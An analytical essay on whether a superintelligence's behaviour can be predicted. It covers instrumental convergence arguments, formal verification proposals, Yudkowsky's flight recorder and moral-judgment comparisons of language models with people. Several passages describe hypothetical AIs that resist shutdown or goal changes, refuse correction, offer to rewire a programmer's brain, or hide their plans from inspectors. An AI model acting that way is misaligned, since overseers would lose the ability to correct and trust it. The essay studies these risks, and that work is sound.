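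Another reader gave the best answer in the original discussion, and it makes the same point as RandomBlue. If you knew the odds of the ball going left or right at every bumper, you could work out that it would reach the bottom. You could not work out that Kasparov would win just from the odds on each of his moves, because you would also have to know that he was trying to win. A practical test of this difference is to block the path. The ball stops behind a barrier placed across the pinball table, but the friend takes another road when one is closed.

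A reader who knew control theory, the study of self-regulating devices, found the drive unremarkable because a thermostat's results are predictable in the same way. He added that you can detect such a device inside a sealed box if the result stays the same while the actions vary. This is true and useful, but it doesn't help with a machine that nobody has built, because there is nothing to observe yet.

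Yudkowsky said he could predict his arrival only if he knew that the friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route, and knew the city well enough. The forecast depends on all three. An equally confident forecast that they will reach the airport will be wrong if the friend secretly wants him to stay another week, even if the friend drives just as skilfully. It will also be wrong if the friend means well but moved to the city yesterday and has no map.

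To predict the outcome, an observer needs to know the agent's goal and its competence in the domain. A superintelligence is highly competent, roughly by definition, but the definition doesn't specify its goal, so the forecast depends mainly on identifying that goal. A clumsy agent with a bad goal may fail to achieve it, so an observer who misjudges the goal may not be far wrong about the outcome. With a highly competent agent, the same mistake leads directly to a wrong forecast.

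Even if we knew an AI's goal, predicting the outcome would involve two complications that don't show up in Kasparov's games against Mr. G. First, the outcome depends on how competent the AI is relative to its opposition. If two equally able superintelligences wanted incompatible things, we could know both goals and still be unable to say which would succeed, just as the Elo formula gives equal players an expected score of 0.5 each. Second, the players' goals in chess cover the only result they care about, but elsewhere a goal can leave open other results that matter to people. Knowing the goal of Minsky's machine lets us predict that it will solve the Riemann hypothesis, but not that its owners will die as a result.

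### Three ways to know what it will aim at

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out three grounds for predicting a superintelligence's motives. He first explained why people can't assume that it will want something sensible. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

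One ground for predicting what an agent will pursue is its designers' skill. If they can build it to stably pursue a goal they choose, anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict that goal before the agent exists. We would then be in the position of the passenger on the way to the airport. But this assumes that the designers can say what they want, give the machine exactly that goal, and keep the goal in place while the machine changes. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be hard. An outsider would also have to take the designers' word that they had succeeded, unless she could find the goal by inspecting the design.

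A superintelligence might instead inherit its motives from a person. Engineers might one day scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer and then enhance the copy. People could predict something about the copy's aims from the character of the original. This assumes that the copy is faithful and that the enhancements don't change its motives, and Bostrom warned that both the copying and the enhancements could easily corrupt them. It also assumes that we can tell from how someone behaves in ordinary life what she would do with enormous power, which even a kind and honest person may not know about herself.

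Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction is the most ambitious, because it requires almost no knowledge of the AI's goal. A machine whose goal is to count sand will count more of it if the machine still exists next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will also count more if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. More intelligence, better technology, and more energy and matter would also help it count. The same would be true if its goal were to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

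Arbital gives an example of the opposite case, in which we would be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Suppose we found a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently from one place to another, and that someone intelligent had designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Bostrom qualified the thesis in several ways. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a promise. One with access to reliable experts might not need more intelligence. If rivals already held all the resources within reach, a latecomer might gain nothing by expanding. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals, which Bostrom thought even a modest goal might not restrain. If it wanted only to make 32 paperclips, it could keep acquiring resources forever to recheck the count,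 as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

He also accepted Vinge's Principle. A superintelligence might get its resources by a clever and counterintuitive plan, possibly using physics we haven't discovered. He claimed to predict only that it would seek them. Someone relying on this ground alone would expect the sand-counter to seek energy, but would not know how it would get the energy or what it would use it for.

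### Whether most goals lead to the same means

Philosophers have recently raised several objections to the instrumental convergence thesis, including one to a step in Bostrom's definition. He goes from saying that certain things would help agents with many different goals to saying that many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow replies that being a billionaire would help him with his goals too, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence could get such things with little sacrifice. Gallow responds that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this answer assumes knowledge of the superintelligence's desires that, under the orthogonality thesis, we don't have. He is right about sacrifice, but the chance of failure doesn't depend on what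 an agent wants, and a superintelligence should fail less often than he would.

Gallow then tested the thesis with a mathematical model of an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. The model gives every way the world might turn out, *W*, a number *D*(*W*) for how well it satisfies her. Since we know nothing about her desires, Gallow treats these numbers as random. They are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all worlds of *D*(*W*) times the probability of *W* if she does *A*.

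If Sia has only two acts to choose from and her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either. Every set of desires that favours the first act has an equally probable mirror image, with each value flipped to the other side of the average, that favours the second. For example, she is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone if those are her only options.

Some convergence does appear when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, or makes a series of choices. Gallow found that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle, so the act is seldom the best choice or the worst. When the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum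 of the squares of its probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for one that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

She also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two prizes later, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes instead of a single fixed one. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three. For much the same reason, she prefers to have more choices later. If she has to take one of ten prizes offered one at a time, the first will be her favourite only one time in ten, and otherwise she does better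 to wait.

Gallow doesn't think this is the beginning of a case for expecting Sia to seek survival and power. He describes a game in which she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Roulette has more choices after it, so if the options don't otherwise differ, random desires will tend to make her play. He accepts only one of Bostrom's five means, the preservation of desires, and only for many decisions, not all. Even when Sia is more likely to do one thing than another, she may still be unlikely to do it. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

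Gallow's result for two acts seems to me less damaging than it first appears, because energy and matter are useful mainly for making new outcomes possible. A choice between two fixed gambles leaves this benefit out. A model that allows later choices includes it, and there Gallow does find a bias in the direction Bostrom expected. In the roulette game, the safe option ends the game, so staying alive doesn't bring more choices as it usually would. Both sides' arguments are also open to doubt because they assume that a machine's desires are random, and nobody plans to build one that way. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but says it would be fair to expect a machine trained for a task to want to do that task.

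In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to say that resources "promote" a goal. If it means that they make success more likely, the claim depends on what they are compared with. He imagines someone warning us that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are, because eating people would serve those goals better than eating poison. That comparison is correct, but it should worry us only if Brett has no other options.

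Sharadin thinks the case for convergence has the same flaw. Extreme resources serve almost any goal better than no resources, but few agents will ever face that choice. He denies that extreme resources also serve almost any goal better than moderate ones, which would be alarming if true. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

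Bostrom's paperclip-checker partly answers this. An agent that cares only about the probability of success can nearly always use more resources to raise it from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. But this answer works only if the agent loses nothing it values by acquiring them, and someone who wants gum right now would lose time. Gallow makes the same point about a Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. So it matters how many of the goals a real machine might have are like wanting gum right now and how many are like wanting to be absolutely sure about the paperclips, and none of these arguments establishes that.

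Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. Like Gallow, he treats an agent's final goals as random and assumes that it maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's goal we often can't say which option gives it more power. For example, whether a machine gains more power from a fleet of ships or a library of patents depends on its goal.

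Tarsney thinks the difficulty shrinks for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wanted, so hardly any goal would give it a reason to prefer less power. If this is right, instrumental convergence is of little use for predicting what an agent with ordinary prospects will do, but much more useful for predicting what a superintelligence that could take over the world will do.

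It still doesn't follow that such a machine would try. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A forecast of catastrophe needs the third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he argues that the leading arguments establish at most the first two.

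Thorstad accepts that machines will probably have slightly wrong goals. A machine that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea, for example, would be harmless. A catastrophe requires a machine that cares far too little about what happens to people, or cares so much about something else that it would sacrifice them. He doubts that training will go that badly wrong, and reports a small experiment. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

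This is weak evidence. A system can answer a question about conduct correctly without behaving well, and as Thorstad says himself, one that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. The bank robbery is a better argument, but it depends on ordinary human scruples, which a machine might lack, according to the orthogonality thesis. That thesis is only about what is possible. To predict that a machine will lack scruples, someone would have to know how its builders are going to make it.

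### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use the difference between actions and outcomes to support a much more confident forecast. They point out that if you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, you can't predict where any particular molecule will go, but you can predict that the ice will melt. In their view, it is similarly hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or exactly how it would defeat us, but easy to predict that everyone would die if someone built it with anything like today's methods.

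Yudkowsky and Soares are right that part of this forecast is easy. If a superintelligence were trying to get rid of us and nothing of similar ability opposed it, we should expect to lose. Our failure to think of a way for it to win would be no more reassuring than a weak chess player's failure to see how Deep Blue could beat him. It is harder to predict whether a superintelligence would have a goal that leads to our deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training would give it strange goals that nobody chose, and that very few strange goals are best achieved by keeping people alive and well.

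We can predict that an ice cube will melt without tracking its molecules because almost any arrangement of them ends in a glass of water. To ignore the details of a machine's goals in the same way, we would have to know that almost any goal it might acquire from training ends in human extinction. That claim is at least as strong as the one Thorstad finds unproven. Gallow looked for something like it by drawing goals at random and didn't find it. Training doesn't draw goals at random, so his result doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. But it does mean that their forecast depends on which goals training actually gives a machine, and someone who doesn't know that can't easily predict the outcome either way.

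## Judging a design instead of predicting its behaviour

If a forecast depends on a machine's goal, one way to learn the goal is to inspect the machine's internals. Builders who found the right goal there could switch the machine on without predicting its behaviour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) defended roughly this view in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They found it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a machine that works across many fields.

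### Toasters and minds

They started with the example of a toaster. Its designer pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. Nothing inside the toaster represents the purpose of making toast, so if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. Engineers design nuclear reactors the same way, by picturing specific events that could happen inside, such as a valve failing or the core getting hotter, and making sure that none of them causes a catastrophe.

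The method breaks down when a machine has to deal with situations that nobody pictured. It had already broken down for Deep Blue, because its programmers couldn't have stored a good move for every position. People are a more extreme case. They do millions of different things to feed themselves, which can be described briefly only by their result. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that designers would have to define safe conduct as conduct whose consequences do not harm humans. A toaster can't follow a rule like that, because it can't work out the consequences of heating something. A machine can follow it only by forecasting the effects of its own actions, so the machine takes over the forecasting from its designers.

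Yudkowsky had illustrated the advantage ten years earlier with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A programmer who tells a traffic-control AI to minimise accidents doesn't need to know which side is safer, because the AI can find out and direct the cars accordingly.

The argument for trusting a design, set out in full, goes like this:

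1. A generally intelligent machine will face situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. So the designers cannot make sure that it is safe by checking what it would do in each situation.
3. If it chooses actions by comparing their expected consequences with a fixed criterion, it will apply the same criterion in situations that nobody foresaw.
4. By inspecting the design, people can find out what the criterion is and confirm that it controls everything the machine does.
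5. A competent machine with the right criterion will act safely.
6. So people can know that the machine is safe without predicting what it will do.

Premises 4 and 5 are the most open to doubt. Premise 1 is close to a definition of general intelligence, and premise 3 is hard to deny as long as the criterion stays fixed. But premise 4 may be false of every design anyone knows how to build. Premise 5 is easy to accept without noticing how much it requires. Someone must have written down the right criterion, and the machine must be right about what its actions will lead to.

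Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew that the conclusion sounds strange. They imagined an engineer who has no idea how his airplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very, very safe. An alchemist could give the same assurance about the Philosopher's Stone. To tell a justified assurance from an unfounded one, they wanted a procedure that declares an AI safe only if it is safe. A procedure that rejects every design would meet this requirement, so a useful one must also be able to approve some designs.

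### What an inspector has to find

A satnav shows what premise 4 involves. An inspector must first identify the criterion, which might be a line of code that scores each route by journey time. She must also know how the criterion leads to action, so she checks that the program compares the routes and displays the one with the best score. Finally, she must be sure that no other process chooses routes. If a programmer has added a few lines that send drivers past a particular burger restaurant, the inspector can be right about the scoring and the comparison but still be wrong about which route drivers will be given.

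Someone can understand an AI's design perfectly and still be unable to predict its effects. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that always chooses whichever option comes first alphabetically. Because that criterion has nothing to do with consequences, the AI's actions would tend to cancel one another out, and someone who knew the criterion would have no idea what state the world would end up in.

It can also be hard to see how a program gets from its criterion to its decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described an imaginary bank whose lending program is never told an applicant's race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a decision tree, which decides by working through a series of explicit questions, an auditor may find that it penalises people who used to live in poor areas. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible. Today's leading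 AI systems are neural networks, so for them premise 4 depends on interpretability, the research that tries to explain such networks from their internal computations.

Yudkowsky advised assuming that an AI's thinking is opaque, in effect warning against relying on premise 4. The opposite assumption, which he called "human-observable cognition", is that people can know for certain that an AI is Friendly. His "flight recorder" would give inspectors more than one chance to catch an AI that hides its thoughts.

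The recorder works because a deterministic computer does exactly the same thing whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments. If a device records every input, including every change to the code, with timing exact to the clock tick, people can later rerun the machine and reconstruct its state at any instant. Suppose an AI decides on Tuesday to disguise its goals and has finished by Wednesday. An inspector who arrives on Thursday will find a goal system that looks normal, but she can use the recording to go back to Tuesday and look for the decision. Another inspector could search the same recording ten years later with better tools, so the AI would have to hide its plan from tools that don't exist yet.

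This is a clever idea, but the extra time helps only while people still control the machine. Inspectors who find the plan ten years after the AI has carried it out are too late to stop it. Inspectors also need to be able to interpret the recording, however complete it is. If nobody can read the state of a neural network today, an exact copy of an earlier state will be no easier to read.

Yudkowsky attached strict conditions to the recorder. It should run from the first version of the AI that can see its own code, and the AI must have no way to alter the recording. Inspectors also can't fully trust any analysis tool that the AI might have touched. Rerunning the AI's entire history would take as much computing as the AI had used since its creation. He expected that only very well-funded projects could afford this, and thought it would reduce anxiety far more than risk. His "poor man's flight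 recorder" is a subsystem that writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a permanent record. The AI helps to build this subsystem while still Friendly. It works only if the wish to hide something appears in the summaries before the AI acts on it, and a human reader recognises that wish.

### What a proof about a chip covers

A proof would be better than an inspector's reading, because readers miss things. In the mid-2000s Yudkowsky compared the assurance he wanted with the proofs engineers produce for computer chips. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its maker can't patch it after sale. So engineers guide a computer towards a proof that the design is correct, and a program checks each step. A person would probably miss an error in a proof of ten billion steps, but a machine-checked proof of that length is as reliable as one of ten steps.

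A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. A proof covers every pair at once, and in 2023 engineers reported a proof for this kind of division that took a computer seven and a half hours.

The proof shows that a description of the circuit agrees with a definition of division. It doesn't show that the factory built the circuit as described, or that none of the transistors will burn out. It also doesn't cover what the numbers stand for. If a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds into a dosing program that uses kilograms, the chip will do the arithmetic correctly and the patient will get more than twice the right dose.

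*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) makes the same distinction for AI. An AI's code runs on a chip, an almost perfectly deterministic environment, so people may be able to prove strong claims about what the AI is trying to do. They can't prove that it will succeed, because success depends on the outside world. Inspecting Deep Blue might show that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will beat Kasparov.

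They thought such limited guarantees could be enough for a well-motivated AI, since it can revise its picture of the world and try again if a tactic fails. That is reasonable when the AI only loses a game of chess, but less so when it has already given everyone a new vaccine that it wrongly believed was safe.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a three-part framework for proofs that cover an AI's effects on the outside world. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failing to is no higher than some limit.

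This differs from what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, because the AI can stay opaque. People instead have to understand the world model and the specification, which may be much simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays chess well. People don't have to follow the proof either, as long as they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

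An invented example shows how such a proof works. A water tank must never contain more than 100 litres, and an AI that nobody understands controls the valve that fills it. In the world model, an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute, a closed valve lets in nothing, and the household may draw off any amount. At the start of each minute, a simple gate reads the level and lets the AI open the valve only if the tank holds 95 litres or less.

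Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres at the start of some minute. If it holds 95 or less, it will hold at most 95 + 5 = 100 a minute later. If it holds more than 95, the valve stays shut and the level can't rise. Either way the tank still holds at most 100 litres, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts within the limit never goes over it. The proof covers every possible AI, including one trying to flood the house, and it doesn't require predicting when the AI would open the valve or when anyone would take a bath.

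The AI may still succeed if the world model is wrong. If the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 7 litres a minute, the tank can go from 95 litres to 102. If the gauge reads 3 litres low, the gate will open the valve when the tank holds 98 litres, and a minute later it may hold 103. An engineer who foresees both problems can set the gate at 90, so that the tank holds at most 93 litres when the valve opens and at most 100 a minute later. But if rain gets in through the lid, no setting is safe, because the tank keeps filling while the valve is shut. The proof contains no mistake in any of these cases. The engineer was wrong about pipes, gauges or weather, and she could have avoided this only by predicting what they would do.

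Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubts about the model weaken a guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a result proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

Suppose the model of the tank has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, even a flawless proof guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of avoiding an overflow (0.999999^525,600 ≈ 0.59). For a 99 per cent guarantee, the chance of an error would have to be about one in 52 million per minute. The true odds may be better, since some errors in the model wouldn't lead to an overflow. But someone has to estimate *ε*, and that estimate is also a forecast. It is hardest to make for a powerful AI because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, such an AI is likely to create unprecedented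 situations.

### Mars landers and viruses

The best-known critic of this programme is Andrew Dickson, who argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

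Dickson thinks the most serious threats are even harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the leading edge of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and says such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

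Dalrymple and colleagues' paper contains two proposals for DNA synthesis. One passage suggests synthesisers that provably cannot make listed pathogens, and another describes an AI that would verify that the risk of harm from any given sequence stays below a set limit. A reader of Dickson's essay thought the paper proposed only the first, and objected that Dickson had attacked something harder. The first proposal looks feasible because it mostly requires a proof about a machine and a list. But it wouldn't protect against a virus that isn't on the list, and a superintelligence might well design one.

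Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that the AI systems people fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But an AI could take over with a good model of only what its own plan involves, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI could choose. Humans might also be unable to check the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues make a stronger reply, that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that in a world model these are at least written down, so that other people can dispute them.

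Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, answered Dickson in the discussion below the essay. He said engineers can design their own systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that can verify every program. People often object that no such method can exist, citing the halting problem (no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop). Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another participant doubted that this would help much, because someone who knew that theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how water behaves under high pressure. In practice, engineers rely on rougher models fitted to experiments, and they can't tell from the fundamental theory where those models fail.

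The best reply to Omohundro in that discussion is about software, where the modelling should be easiest. A programmer can prove that her code will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But if she wants to prove that it will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, she can't even write down the claim, because she would have to list all the ways in which every other computer might break.

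Omohundro then explained that he mainly wanted to protect infrastructure from hostile AI, using software with no security holes and chips that limit how much computing an AI can use. This aim is sensible and much easier to specify, but it means trying to secure everything around the AI instead of judging the AI itself. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that AIs hiding themselves could be a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

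In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues could point only to narrow achievements. Engineers had built world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and had proved that some robots would avoid collisions. Researchers had also used AI to translate simple programs from one language to another, with a proof that both versions did the same thing. Dickson knew of no proof about how any engineered system would behave in the physical world, and thought we would have heard of such proofs because they would be so valuable.

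Omohundro expected faster progress. He reported that several experts thought AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he believed this would "open the floodgates". Better provers do make verification easier, but Dickson had already answered that the hardest work comes before the proof, when people build the model and write the specification, and that even a superb prover can't establish whether rain gets into the tank.

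He also questioned whether outsiders could use the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that rival countries could check one another's AI systems with little trust, much as they check compliance with nuclear treaties. Dickson asked how anyone would know that a given AI system is the one the proof describes. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet cannot find out. Inspectors would need continual access to the hardware and source code, and he doubts that AI companies would allow it.

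### What people meant to ask for

Even if the world model is perfect, the specification may not describe what people want. An AI that never opens the valve will keep the tank below 100 litres, but the household will have no water.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the problem with a story about a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he tries to correct its goals, it refuses, because with different goals it would make fewer copies. In the next version, he makes the AI want him to be satisfied with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be. Both AIs pursue exactly the goals they have. An inspector could read those goals correctly, and a verifier could prove that the AI follows them, without either finding the mistake.

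Yudkowsky's remedy was to build an AI that treats its goals as uncertain guesses about what the programmers meant. Such an AI has a reason to check before it acts and to accept correction. But this makes the inspector's job harder, because she has to judge whether the AI would interpret people correctly in situations she hasn't thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues also take the problem seriously. Suppose the specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. To check this directly, the verifier would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would have to find out what it believes, so the AI could not remain opaque. They could also choose something easier to measure that usually goes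 along with harm, but by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A powerful AI would be unusually good at finding actions that score well on the measure but still do harm.

Colin Allen, in a reply to Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), objected to the idea that engineers choose a target and then calculate a design that hits it. Real engineers, he wrote, start from existing designs and improve them by repeated testing and refinement. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence of the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers with a deeper theory later brought the figure below 0.4 per cent, but they presumably learned some of that theory from the collapses. If people have to learn to specify a superintelligence's goals in the same way, they will need failures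 that they can survive.

### Where the predictions go

A verified design removes the need to predict what the AI will do. In the tank example, the proof would cover a superintelligence as well as a thermostat if the world model were true of both. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce what the model has to get right. It doesn't have to predict people's actions if the proof covers a wide range of them, just as the tank proof held however much water the household used. Engineers can also approve an AI for a limited period, watch for signs that the model is failing, and hand control to a simpler backup system if it does. These precautions work best when the model fails slowly and visibly, and are less useful against an AI that finds a flaw in the model before anyone else does.

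A proof that a machine is safe doesn't help people who need to predict its specific actions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out that judges follow precedent partly so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them. A machine that replaced judges could be provably benevolent and still leave people unable to plan, because they wouldn't know how it would rule.

People who rely on a verified AI don't have to predict what it will do, but they must predict that the world will behave as the world model describes and that they will be content with any outcome the specification allows. With a water tank, both predictions are much easier than guessing what an opaque AI will do, so verification is worthwhile. With a superintelligence that is free to act in the world, the model would have to include everything it could affect, by means that may depend on facts nobody has discovered,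 just as an eleventh-century householder's model would have left out the air conditioner. The specification would have to rule out every outcome people would regret, even ones they have never imagined. Writing both would require already knowing most of what a forecaster wants to know about the world after superintelligence.

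## What it would mean to verify that a seed AI is as good as a human

Comparing two minds takes less knowledge than describing the world they will enter. Yudkowsky relied on this in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he accepted much of what Vinge had claimed. He wrote of "a core of unknowability at the center of the Singularity", and warned that an AI might meet philosophical crises there that people cannot anticipate. Socrates couldn't have anticipated the NASDAQ, but he could have understood it if someone had explained it to him. Yudkowsky feared that we might be more like dogs, unable to understand even with an explanation.

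He therefore wrote that people who build an AI are making a messenger, not "a predictable tool", and that this messenger has to handle any problem it meets "as well and as altruistically as a human".

### Choosing whom to send

Suppose a village has to send someone over a mountain pass that nobody has crossed. The villagers can compare the volunteers, even though they can't write instructions for the far side or predict what their messenger will do there. They don't need to know the risk of an avalanche to choose between the volunteers, because an avalanche would kill any of them.

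Yudkowsky thinks that some mind, either a machine or a human brain copied into a computer, will have to go into the unknown sooner or later. Nobody can remove the risk, so the most that people can do is make sure that no other plan or kind of mind would do better. For that, they need grounds for thinking that the AI would cope at least as well as the alternatives, but they don't need to forecast its actions.

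This still requires some forecasting. The villagers know the volunteers only from life in the village, so they have to assume that the qualities they saw there will also matter on the far side. A good head for heights will help if there are more mountains, but someone chosen for it may be the wrong person to cross an ocean.

Yudkowsky soon moved on from this standard, which belongs to the work he later called obsolete. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. Roughly, it would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. By the middle of the decade he also wanted a different kind of evidence, something like an engineer's proof about a chip, that would hold even after the AI rewrote itself. But the human standard is still in use, because every study that compares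 a chatbot with a person on moral questions relies on some version of it.

### Which human, and good in what way

"A human" could mean almost anyone. When Yudkowsky discussed who gets to decide what Friendliness is, he named Martin Luther King as the target and asked for at least as much philosophical sophistication as any human has ever had. He also didn't want the AI to inherit one programmer's opinions. He divided a person into mental equipment that nearly everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs, and he wanted the AI's morality to rest on only the first two. He thought that if someone added up what all humans want, the selfish desires would mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours somebody different, while the altruistic desires would reinforce one another.

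Altruists can still disagree with each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments of cases such as a patient refusing treatment. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks, but MedEthEx needed one definite answer to every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Yudkowsky proposed settling the most basic questions of fairness by majority vote. His example was two children arguing over a candy bar, where nearly everyone agrees that each should get half. A vote on euthanasia would also produce an answer, but the losing side would have no reason to think that answer was right.

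The phrase "as good as" is also ambiguous. Suppose a town wants to know whether its new magistrate is as good as the old one. It could check whether she reaches the same verdicts in the same cases, or whether her written judgments are as well reasoned. It could find out whether she stays fair when she is tired, witnesses lie to her or someone offers her a bribe. Or it could ask whether she would still be fair after ten promotions had put her in charge of the whole country. An AI could match a human in any one of these ways and fall short in the others.

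### The same verdicts

To show that an AI reaches the same verdicts as people, researchers need to collect a fair sample of moral cases, get verdicts on them from many people, and measure how often those people disagree with each other. If the AI disagrees with a typical person no more often than another person does, it is as good as a human in this sense, at least for cases like those in the sample.

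*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison between people and GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on 464 moral scenarios that psychologists had already used. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. But correlation measures only how closely the ratings rise and fall together, so a model that judged every act two points more harshly than people do would have a correlation of exactly 1 and might never give the same rating as a human. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites later work that looked beyond correlation and found only weak agreement with people.

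Models can lean the same way as people but not to the same degree, as the Moral Machine experiment shows. Participants choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the experiment measures how much each characteristic raises a person's chance of being spared. For people, obeying the law raises it by 40 percentage points. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put the figure at about 80 points for most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family. These models also favoured humans over pets more strongly than people do (90 points against 60) and favoured the young less strongly (20 against 50). Their preference for saving the larger group was close to the human figure.

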